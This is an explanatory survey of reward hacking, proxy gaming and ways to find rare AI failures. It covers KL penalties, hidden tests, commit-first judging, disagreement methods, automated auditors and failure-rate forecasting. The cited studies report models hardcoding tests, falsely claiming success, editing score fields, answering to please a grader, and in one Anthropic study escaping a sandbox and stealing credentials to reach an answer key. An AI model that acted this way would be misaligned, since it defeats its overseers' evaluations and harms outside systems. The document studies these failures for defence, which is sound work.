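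This is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the new model often produces outputs that the reference model almost never would. Training then tries to maximise

average score − β · KL(P‖Q)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each output by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

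Suppose that one output in 50,000 undeservedly scores x points more than the others, which all score the same. If x is 2β, the new model produces the overrated output about 0.015% of the time, which is still rare. If x is 10β, it does so 31% of the time, and if x is 20β, 99.99% of the time. The penalty therefore works well against small errors. To limit a large one, the developers have to raise β, which also gives up some of the real improvement.

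A real reward model makes errors of many sizes, so the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa and colleagues write the score as U = V + X, where V is an output's true usefulness and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve, or exactly, if

e^(tx) · Pr(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0

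The normal distribution is light-tailed. When V and X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the penalty works as developers hope. As they weaken it, the average usefulness of the best policy grows without limit, even though errors also inflate the score.

When errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a policy can score extremely high with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy and be no more useful. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain output once in a trillion times, and that output gets an undeserved score of a million. A new policy that produces it once in 100,000 times has an average score about 10 higher, yet its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.00015. It otherwise behaves exactly like the reference policy, so it's no more useful.

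The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues describe these policies as one of several families that score well, and they point out that the problem can't occur if the reward has an upper limit. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, rated 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and its ratings were roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails.

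A sample of 16,000 has a 73% chance of missing an output that occurs once in 50,000 times, so it is weak evidence about the far end of the tail. Kwa and colleagues therefore also used an optimisation method to search for texts with high ratings. The highest-rated text they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. It was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average rating by only about 0.02. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty would have worked against the errors that the search could find in this reward model. But the guarantee also requires usefulness and error to be independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. In the server example they are plainly related, because the scorer overrates the scripts that tidy most aggressively.

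### Gaming on coding and agent tasks

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AI systems routinely hardcode test cases, train on the test set and downplay problems in order to score well. How often they do so depends heavily on the task and the scoring.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, measured the effect of an ordinary best-of-n search on small Python tasks. In each round, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs. Half of each program's score came from unit tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The judge was set up as the documentation of a widely used evaluation tool recommends. The two best programs became the starting point for the next round, and a run of twelve rounds produced 96 programs. Hidden tests, whose results were kept from the search, checked whether each program was correct. Gozel counted a program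 as *diverged* if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests.

One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch, so that 1–2 and 2–3 become 1–3. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs diverged from the specification. The winning program also merged 1–2 with 3–4, which don't touch. The judge found the line responsible, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. By the last round, the average score was 0.97 in one run and 0.96 in the other, but the programs passed only two thirds of the hidden checks.

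The mistake wasn't rare to begin with. Only six programs in the first run and three in the second did not diverge, so at least two of the first eight programs in the first run and five of the first eight in the second must have diverged. The experiment therefore shows that a search can preserve and spread an error the judge favored, but not that it can find a one-in-50,000 error. On a second task, reading durations written as text, 37 programs diverged in one run and 41 in the other, but both runs ended with correct programs. On the other two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct code from the start and no programs diverged.

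Agents have more ways to cheat on larger tasks. According to Gozel, the coding company Cursor found that restricting what agents could retrieve changed their measured success on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems, by up to 20.7 percentage points. Presumably some agents had been looking up answers instead of working them out.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to game its scoring without being asked. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games with deliberate loopholes. In one, models answered questions and reported whether their answers were correct. When audits were infrequent, they learned to report success regardless of whether they were right. In another, they learned to alter a field containing their score instead of solving the task. Cheating learned in one game often carried over to others.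 Because the models also improved at the intended tasks, a developer who watched only the average could easily have missed the cheating.

### Visible and hidden tests

A test is *visible* here if its results influence training or selection, even if the model never reads it. Hidden tests are very good at catching a program that has only memorised the visible answers, because such a program fails on almost any other input.

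The hidden tests also exposed the interval bug. Gozel's visible tests checked that 1–2 and 2–3 merge, but both the correct and faulty programs merge them, and no other visible test used an input on which the programs differ. The hidden tests used randomly generated inputs, and the first one caught the bug because the bug affects a large share of inputs. A thousand random hidden tests would probably miss a failure on one input in 50,000, just as visible ones would.

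Before relying on the hidden tests, Gozel wrote sixteen deliberately broken programs to see whether the tests would reject them. The tests rejected fifteen but passed one that sorted the caller's list of intervals instead of a copy. One hidden check was supposed to catch this, but the list it used was already in order, so sorting it changed nothing.

Gozel chose the broken programs by hand, and they may not resemble the faults a search would find, so catching fifteen of sixteen doesn't mean the tests detect 94% of faults. The exercise is more useful for exposing specific gaps. From it, Gozel also learned that only the visible tests covered one task's error handling, and then fixed that gap.

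Gozel also checked for the opposite problem by looking for a sentence in the task description that justified each hidden check. Two checks had none, including the one with the sorted list, so the sixteenth program broke a rule that wasn't in the written task. Whether it departed from the specification depends on what the person who set the task intended, and programmers usually don't want a function to rearrange a list they pass to it. Neither check affected the number of diverged programs.

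Another measure is whether a hidden check adds anything to the visible tests. Gozel calls a check *reachable* if some known incorrect program fails it while passing every visible test. Twelve of the thirteen checks were reachable, and the exception was again the one with the sorted list. Counting all thirteen would have made the tests look slightly more thorough than they were.

Hidden tests also stop being truly hidden if developers use them to choose which version to release, for example by training 100 versions of an assistant and releasing the one with the best hidden score. If a fault scores higher on the tests than the correct behaviour, versions with that fault have an advantage, and the more versions the developers compare, the more likely they are to release one that has it. A fault that the tests merely overlook gives no such advantage, since a correct version scores just as well.

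### Evaluations that share the proxy's fault

In the server example, an evaluation that used the scorer would show quality rising from 0.45 to 0.96 as the company went from one candidate to 50,000. By the expert's standard, quality fell from 0.45 to 0.33. The evaluation would miss the harmful scripts, and each one would raise the average score.

The same thing can happen to the file assistant. Suppose every overwrite is labeled harmless in both the training and test data. An assistant that correctly asks before overwriting an only copy is marked wrong once in 50,000 actions and scores 99.998%, while the faulty assistant scores 100%. A larger test set labeled the same way would only make the developers more confident in the wrong ranking.

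One defence is to make the judge solve the task itself before it sees a candidate, and then accept the candidate only if it matches. Gozel calls this *commit-first judging*, and cites a study by Zhou in which it reduced the share of wrong answers that a judge accepted to 1.2%. Telling the judge to reason step by step with the candidate already in view left that share at 71.9%. Gozel examined 24 default judge settings from eight widely used evaluation frameworks and found that none used commit-first judging, while nine used the step-by-step version. (Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the programs' results and the tests.)

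On the interval task, commit-first judging reduced the number of diverged programs from 90 and 93 to zero in both runs. On the duration task, it increased the number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution to that task accepted malformed durations. One run mostly recovered, but in the other the programs ended with the same hidden score as the judge's faulty solution, 0.667, while their average evaluation score was 0.99.

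Gozel then asked the judges to solve each task three times. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task once, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved it all three times. Neither ever solved the duration task. As a judge on the interval task with the original settings, Haiku let only four of 96 programs diverge, so a more capable judge isn't always safer. Opus's low success rate also suggests that commit-first judging worked on the interval task partly because Opus happened to commit to a correct solution. Asking a judge to solve the tasks costs pennies, but marking its answers still requires correct hidden checks.

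### Models that learn to seek reward

A model can also learn to pay attention to the grader in general, instead of learning one loophole at a time. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from late in a training run without safety training. The model received a request for a random odd number, along with a stray block of data indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. It reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4.

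To measure this tendency, the researchers used the method of contrastive beliefs from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders prefer one coding style and another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The *grader gap* is the difference between the two copies in how often they use a given style:

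grader gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers its opposite

If the first copy uses the style 90% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one run. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the job. The model's beliefs about what graders rewarded affected whether it kept the promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

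The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. The gap was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, and 33 in the original. The o3 results come from a single run that included no safety training, so they don't show how strongly the released model seeks reward.

Training can make such a tendency more common without rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to relate changes in a trait to its association with reproductive success. In the paper's simulations, the reward never depended on the trait, but the trait still became more common when it accompanied high-quality actions and less common when it accompanied poor ones.

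Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make traits spread during training. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure, favouring reward-seeking. Suppose training consists of a million updates. With ten environments, about 100,000 updates can reinforce a trick that works in only one of them, and with 10,000 environments, only about 100 can. Seeking reward can work in every environment, so all million updates can reinforce it with either number of environments. This holds only if what the model learns in one environment transfers to the others, as a comment on *Physics of RL* points out.

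Like reward-seeking, wanting to help the user is a strategy that works across environments. Variety alone favours both over narrow tricks, but environments that reward cheating favour reward-seeking over helping. Developers can counter this with other training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI researchers mixed a small share of training on traits such as truthfulness into a model's reinforcement learning, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks covering reward hacking, deception and other problems. A reward-seeker might also do well on some of those benchmarks by working out what they reward, so the improvement doesn't show which strategy the model had learned.

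*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, shows that a good evaluation result can be misleading. The researchers trained a large model on 80 real training environments that they knew were open to cheating. The model appeared aligned in evaluations without a clear grader, or without a harmful action that would earn a high reward. But in simulations based on recent security incidents, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The version it was trained from never made unauthorised attacks.

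The harmful behaviour was common in those simulations, so the researchers could see it without running millions of tests. They needed situations in which cheating would earn a high score, and a way to judge the model's actions independently of that score.

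## Searching for cases where concept and specification differ

A test of 10,000 actions drawn at random from the company's work has an 82% chance of missing the file assistant's fault. A tester who lists twenty ways to lose data and tries each on a spare server will probably find it in an afternoon. One overwritten file is enough to show that the fault exists, but the assistant's score on those twenty tasks would be a poor estimate of how often it errs in ordinary use, because the tester chose them for being dangerous.

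Such a search needs a way to generate cases, a way to choose the ones likely to fail, and a trustworthy judge of the answers. Here a script could create files with and without copies, the tester's list guides the choice of cases, and a developer who knows which losses the company can't reverse judges the answers.

A tester who can make up cases may need far fewer of them than one who can only pick from a log. Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, analyses a simple version of this problem. A learner asks for labels to locate a flat boundary that passes through a fixed point and separates two kinds of case. If the learner may ask about any point, the number of labels needed to reach an error rate of ε grows roughly with log(1/ε). A learner limited to points in a sample can often do nearly as well if the sample is large enough. But in three or more dimensions,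 for any sample size fixed in advance, there is a distribution on which this learner needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε. For an error rate of 1/50,000, log₂(1/ε) is about 16, while 1/ε is 50,000.

In the hard distributions in Sharma's proof, the informative points are so rare that a sample almost never includes them. An assistant's learned concept is much more complicated than a flat boundary, but a log of the file assistant's work can also lack the informative cases. If the log contains no case of overwriting a file's only copy, the tester can't select one from it but can create one with a script in a second.

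The judge can be harder to supply. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that reward functions may be wrong in exactly the rare cases a search is meant to find.

### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of guided search in reinforcement learning in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They tested agents that drove a simulated car, which failed if the car hit a wall, and agents that controlled a simulated human body, which failed if the body fell over. Before each run, the tester could choose the shape of the car's track or the body's initial pose.

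Failures of the finished agents were too rare to learn from. A typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, although its whole training had taken only about 300,000. Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often, so the researchers used the records of its training:

1. For each training episode, they recorded the starting conditions, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed.
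2. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions and the stage of training.
3. To test the finished agent, they drew many starting conditions at random and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. They repeated this with a fresh draw until the agent failed.

The table gives the average number of episodes needed to find one failure. Each entry is the median for five agents, with the range in brackets.

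| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, this reduced the search from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The search uses only the order of the predicted probabilities, so the same poses would rank highest even if every probability were a thousand times too high.

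A simpler method, restarting the agent from conditions in which it had failed during training, took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid case. It found no failures for one agent, presumably because that agent had learned to handle those poses but remained vulnerable to others.

Uesato and colleagues say that their method depends on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the finished agent's failures. This is plausible for a body that falls from awkward poses, but could easily be false for the file assistant. Its training data contained 800 permanent deletions and no overwrite of an only copy, so deletions caused any file loss during training. A predictor trained on those losses would lead the tester to check deletions, which the finished assistant handles correctly.

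### The injury classifier

The simulator in those experiments could detect whether a body had fallen. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried a task whose results only people could judge. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that took three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The aim was for it to almost never miss one.

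The researchers used *adversarial training*, which means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and then training the model on them. The first round used examples contractors wrote by hand, and the next used GPT-3 paraphrases of those examples. For the last round, the researchers gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimate of injury.

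Failures became harder to find. With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, the averages were 20 and 44 minutes. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of the remaining failures probably predated the extra training.

An ordinary test could not detect this improvement. The researchers ran the original classifier and the three later versions on 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. One version missed three injuries and the others missed two each. Two misses in 100,033 snippets is nearly the same as the file assistant's error rate. At that rate, even a test this large can't distinguish a classifier that takes 13 minutes to fool from one that takes 26.

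The low number of misses was partly due to a very strict threshold. The classifiers rejected any continuation they rated more than about 0.2% likely to involve injury, and so rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. This did little harm in this task, because the story-writing model could generate another continuation, and human raters judged the filtered stories to be about as good as unfiltered ones. The same threshold would make the file assistant ask many needless questions.

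Contractors could still fool the classifier at the end of the project. Most of their later examples were borderline, such as one in which a character meets her dead father in the afterlife, which only implies that he has died. But the researchers could construct blatant ones. After the paper came out, one of them spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies at once. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. The team later suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' attacks.

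The time needed to find a failure therefore depends on the searcher as well as the system. If that time doubles, there may be fewer failures left, or the remaining ones may be of a kind these contractors were not looking for.

### Finding cases by disagreement

Both of these searches looked for the failures of one particular model. Another approach is to look for inputs whose correct answer the training data don't determine. If two predictors fit all the labelled examples but disagree on a new input, and the specification determines the answer, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers used a similar idea to find gaps in written specifications by comparing the answers of twelve language models.

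Simply training several predictors may not be enough, since they may all share a bias towards the same rule. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, therefore train predictors to differ. In their running example, every labelled photograph of a cow has grass in the background and every labelled photograph of a camel has sand, so a classifier can get them all right by looking only at the background. The method works as follows:

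1. Collect unlabelled photographs from the setting where the classifier will be used, including some cows on sand.
2. Train a network with two or more outputs, called heads, each of which must classify the labelled photographs correctly.
3. At the same time, penalise the heads if the answer of one helps to predict the answer of another on the unlabelled photographs.
4. Find the unlabelled photographs on which the heads differ most, and ask a person to label a few of them.
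5. Keep the head that agrees best with the person.

The penalty in step 3 is the mutual information between the two heads' answers:

I(Y₁; Y₂) = the sum, over all pairs of answers, of p(y₁, y₂) · log( p(y₁, y₂) / (p(y₁) · p(y₂)) )

The mutual information between the heads' answers is zero when the answers are statistically independent. Rewarding the heads for giving opposite answers would not work as well, because a head could do that by using the same background as the other head and reversing its answer. Mutual information is also high in that case, so penalizing it pushes the heads towards different features.

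Lee and colleagues tested the method on pictures of land birds and water birds, altered so that the background always matched the bird in the labelled data. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst. Their method scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of independently trained networks. Letting a person choose between those two networks raised their score only to 36.0%, because neither had learned to use the bird itself. With four labels from the new setting, the method outperformed two alternatives that used 128. It did much worse on a set of celebrity photographs, where its worst-group accuracy was 55%.

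The unlabelled data have to include inputs on which the intended and unintended rules disagree. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, varied the share of unlabelled inputs on which the two rules agree. The method of Lee and colleagues worked best when that share was one half, and a related method that rewards outright disagreement worked best when it was zero. At other shares, each method's accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and as the share approached one, both methods did no better than guessing. The choice of network and pretraining also mattered, and using the second-best choice lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Training more than two predictors did not meaningfully improve the results.

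Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, has worked on a similar approach called *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of a system rewarded for images of happy people. In its training data, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has the word "sad". When the system is shown an unsmiling face with "happy" written on it, it should produce two candidates for what was being rewarded, the expression and the text.

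A picture has countless features, including every curve of every letter. To decide which ones to consider, Armstrong suggests using the unlabelled data to find features that don't always occur together. He also says that no theory guarantees that a concept can or can't be extended safely.

*CoinRun* describes how Armstrong and his co-authors applied this to the video game in which an agent had learned to go right instead of getting the coin. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without any reward information. The algorithm then produced two candidate reward functions and showed a person a high-scoring image for each. The person picked the candidate that rewarded getting the coin, and the agent trained further on it. The agent then got the coin on 71.7% of new levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates,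 without human input, got it on 65.4%. The algorithm is proprietary, so others cannot easily judge how much the result depends on this game.

### Disagreement in the file assistant's training data

The file assistant's developers could use the same steps, training two heads on the 40,000 labelled actions and pushing them to differ on unlabelled ones. One head might learn to ask before deletions and the other before any irreversible loss. The heads would then disagree about overwriting the only copy of a file, and the developers would see that case near the top of the list. If they decided that the assistant should ask, that one answer would eliminate the deletions-only rule. If they couldn't agree, they would have found a case that the specification does not settle.

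The company's ordinary log is a poor source of unlabelled actions for this purpose, because the two rules agree on 99.998% of it, and Benoit and colleagues found that the methods fail when agreement is close to complete. The archive-merging job would be a better source, since one in ten of its actions overwrites an only copy, but the rules would still agree on 90% of them. The developers could also generate actions with a script that randomly varies the number of copies, file type, command and folder. They would not need to suspect overwriting in particular, but they would have to think of varying the number of copies.

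The person who answers also needs the relevant facts. "Save report.docx" looks harmless to a developer who can't see that the old version exists nowhere else.

A disagreement between the two heads doesn't show which rule the assistant already in use has learned, so the developers still have to test that assistant with a task that involves overwriting an only copy. If it asks before overwriting, they have still found a case that their training data doesn't cover and that a later version might get wrong.

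### Agents with equal scores

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluators should routinely look for differences between agents with the same score. In one of their invented scenarios, two coding agents both make a program pass all its tests, but one fixes the bug and the other hardcodes the answers to the failing cases. In another, two customer-service agents get equally good ratings, one by working through each complaint and the other by immediately offering a refund.

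They state the problem in general terms. Let M(a) be agent a's score, and let φ(a) be a property we care about, such as whether the agent asks before every irreversible action. If there are two agents a and b with

M(a) = M(b) but φ(a) ≠ φ(b)

then the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test B examines what the agents do along the way or under altered conditions, and should satisfy

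if φ(a) ≠ φ(b), then B(a) ≠ B(b)

A test that meets this standard for all agents must give different results for any two that differ in φ, however rarely the difference shows. A practical test usually separates only some of those pairs, and its designer must have φ in mind.

A good first step is to change one feature of the environment at a time. A tester could give the file assistant the same save command twice, once when a second copy of the old file exists and once when it doesn't. An assistant that follows the intended rule asks before saving only when there is no second copy. One that follows the narrower rule never asks, and one that has learned to ask before every save asks both times. A test on typical actions might not distinguish these three rules.

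The paper proposes a research programme and reports no new experiment, but the earlier work it cites suggests that the problem is real. In some standard robot simulations, controllers that only switched a motor fully on or fully off scored as well as conventional ones, although they could damage a physical machine. In others, simple oscillators that ignored the robot's sensors were competitive with learned controllers, and kept working when sensor noise badly degraded the learned ones. Cherep and colleagues also describe a tool that alters shopping websites while an agent is using them. Researchers using it found that leading agents were far more sensitive than people to prices, ratings and nudges.

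### Automated auditors

Designing such tests by hand is slow, and since 2025 researchers have increasingly given the work to language models. *ANCHOR* (2026) summarises several of these systems. One set of auditing agents looks for behaviour such as deception and hidden goals, and its developers used it to test Claude Opus 4 before release. In Petri, an auditor model writes a scenario, talks to the target model over many turns, and simulates the tools the target uses. Bloom examines a particular behaviour in more depth.

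*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that auditing agents uncovered a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. The agents also built evaluations and found other worrying behaviour.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, created a larger set of targets by training 56 language models. Each model was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to some country, and not to admit it when asked. They then had an investigator agent examine the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the target, which suggests that generating cases was an important bottleneck.

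All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so testing on them can't measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none. An auditor that reported a hidden behaviour in every model would always be right that one existed, though often wrong about what it was. Researchers could measure these false alarms by including unaltered models among the targets without telling the auditor which they were.

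People who search for failures also raise false alarms. In Redwood's final round of attacks, contractors submitted 1,584 snippets that they believed were injurious. Other labellers agreed on about 84% of them, so roughly one in six was a false alarm.

For rare faults, the number of false alarms can matter more than their rate. Suppose an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions. In 50,000 typical actions, it will raise about 500 false alarms and, if it works, flag the one action that overwrites the only copy of a file. In 1,000 scenarios written to put data at risk, five of which lead to the same failure, it will raise about ten false alarms and, if it works, flag all five failures. A developer can check 15 reports by rerunning each scenario and inspecting the files. Reports about motives, such as an alleged secret loyalty, are much harder to check this way.

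An auditor's findings also depend on the scenarios that people supply. *ANCHOR* describes Petri as a tool for testing hypotheses that researchers specify. If the file assistant's developers ask an auditor to check whether the assistant destroys data without permission, the auditor may well test overwriting. If they ask whether the assistant requests permission before deleting files, the auditor may write a thousand scenarios about deletion, all of which the assistant passes. Anthropic's automated auditor provoked severely harmful actions from Claude Mythos 5 in most runs, but only after real incidents had supplied the scenario.

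An auditor can also miss failures by refusing to act maliciously. *ANCHOR* studies command-line coding agents using auditors that play malicious users. The paper reports that existing auditors either refuse this role or fail to get the target to produce harmful programs, which makes the target look safer than it is.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no fault is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have found a fault that was there. Let a be the probability, before the search, that the system has a certain fault, and let s be the probability that the search would find the fault if it existed. If the search finds nothing, Bayes' theorem gives

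probability that the fault exists = a(1 − s) / [ a(1 − s) + (1 − a) ]

Suppose there is a 20% chance (a) that a model has a fault affecting one action in 50,000. If the fault exists, a random test of 10,000 actions has an 18% chance (s) of finding it, so a clean result lowers the probability of the fault only to 17%. A clean result from a search with a 90% chance of finding the fault would lower it to 2.4%.

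Developers can estimate s by planting faults and counting how many the search finds, much as Gozel used deliberately broken programs to check a set of hidden tests. The file assistant's developers could make 20 altered copies of it, such as one that cancels an expiring domain name without asking and another that sends an unreviewed price list to customers. They would mix these with unaltered copies and give them all to testers who don't know which are which.

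Twenty faults give only a rough estimate of s. If the testers find 18, the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. Finding all 20 would still leave doubt, because a search that misses 14% of such faults would find all 20 about one time in 20.

The estimate applies to faults like the planted ones. A fault that appears in one action in a hundred is a poor substitute for one that appears in one in 50,000, and how researchers plant the fault also matters. Sheshadri and colleagues found that hidden behaviours were easier to detect when the target had learned them from synthetic documents than from demonstrations. Further training the target not to admit the behaviour made detection even harder. An auditor's success rate could therefore depend on which models the researchers used.

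Planted faults can also leave marks that natural ones may lack. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* examined 33 models trained on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking cakes. Comparing each model's internal activity with that of the original model often revealed the topic, even when the models were reading unrelated web pages. An agent given these comparisons was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. Such models may be unrealistic substitutes for those with more ordinary training, according to the paper. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, but it sometimes made the model learn the planted behaviour less well, and other artefacts may remain.

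In other respects, planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. The models in *AuditBench* deny their hidden behaviour, whereas the file assistant has no reason to hide that it overwrites files. If asked whether it would request permission before overwriting the only copy of a file, it might answer no.

A more realistic method is to let the fault arise the way natural faults do. The developers could remove every example of some irreversible action, such as cancelling a domain name, from the training data, train the assistant as usual, and check privately whether it now cancels domains without asking. If it does, the test fault came from underspecification rather than special training. Each attempt requires a full training run, and some will produce no fault because the assistant generalises correctly.

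Even a realistic set of planted faults can give too high an estimate of s after developers have searched for faults and fixed the ones they found. Suppose a system starts with ten faults that the testers' methods find easily and ten that they almost never find. After one round of searching and repair, nearly all the remaining faults are the hard-to-find kind. If the developers then plant equal numbers of both kinds, the testers will find about half of the planted faults, but their chance of finding each original fault that remains will be close to zero.

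## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

A search can show that a fault exists, but developers also want to know how often users will run into it. They can estimate that rate by counting failures in a random sample of tests only if some of the tests fail. If 1,000 tests all pass, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, so the model might fail anywhere from zero to about 3,000 times in its first million uses. To get a better estimate from the same number of tests, the tester has to learn more from each test than whether the model passed.

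### Forecasting from near misses

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer 999 times and a harmful one the next. The *elicitation probability* of a prompt, written p, is the probability that a sampled answer shows a given unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a p of 0.1% will almost certainly pass a single test, and so will one with a p of one in a billion, but the first is much closer to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to forecast what a model will do on far more prompts than anyone has tested:

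1. Draw test prompts from the same source as the prompts to come, and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. Write S(τ) for the share of prompts that score above τ. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(τ) ≈ aτ + b.
4. Extend the line to find Q(n), the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Since S(Q(n)) = 1/n, the line gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
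5. Convert that score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods. For many distributions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, for which log S(τ) becomes a straight line at high scores. They have only a loose argument for expecting that form here, so the main evidence for the method is how well it predicts.

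Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts and the fitted line has a = −6.286 and b = −19.06. For n = 1,000, log n is 6.91, so Q(n) is −1.93, which corresponds to a p of about 0.1%. For a million prompts, log n is 13.82 and Q(n) is −0.83, so p is about 10%.

| Number of prompts | Forecast p of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 3.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% |

Trying each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly produce no failures. Yet the forecast is that a million prompts will include one that fails in about one of every ten attempts. The worst prompt could well fail more often than that, because the chance that at least one of n prompts scores above Q(n) is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%.

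### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of failure. For misuse, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances, and measured how likely each prompt was to draw out the harmful answer. For misaligned actions, they generated about 100,000 sets of background instructions like those a developer might write for a sales or medical assistant. With each set, they measured how likely the tested model was to choose, for example, the power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question.

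They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results on much larger sets, mostly 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The table gives the average error as a factor, so 10 means ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through top ten scores | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest p | 50 | 240 |
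| Misuse: share of prompts with p above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 20 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions: highest p | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts with p above a threshold | 11 | 13,000 |

Those forecasts were off by an average factor of 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the average. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous for developers than ones that are too high, and the line gave too low a figure 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

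Jones and colleagues also found that small failure probabilities can add up over many prompts, so at least one failure can be likely even when no single prompt is likely to cause one.

Most of the misuse results replace p with the probability that the model produces one exact harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without sampling any answers. But a model could give the same information in other words, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looking for a key term. Their forecasts of the highest p were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about three for simply reporting the highest p in the test set.

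The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, the same as in the worked example. Jones and colleagues suggest that the line would extend further, but they didn't test that or what happens when the later prompts come from a different source.

### When the forecast misses a separate kind of failure

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out mathematically where the errors come from. For the highest score in a large deployment, they showed that

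forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

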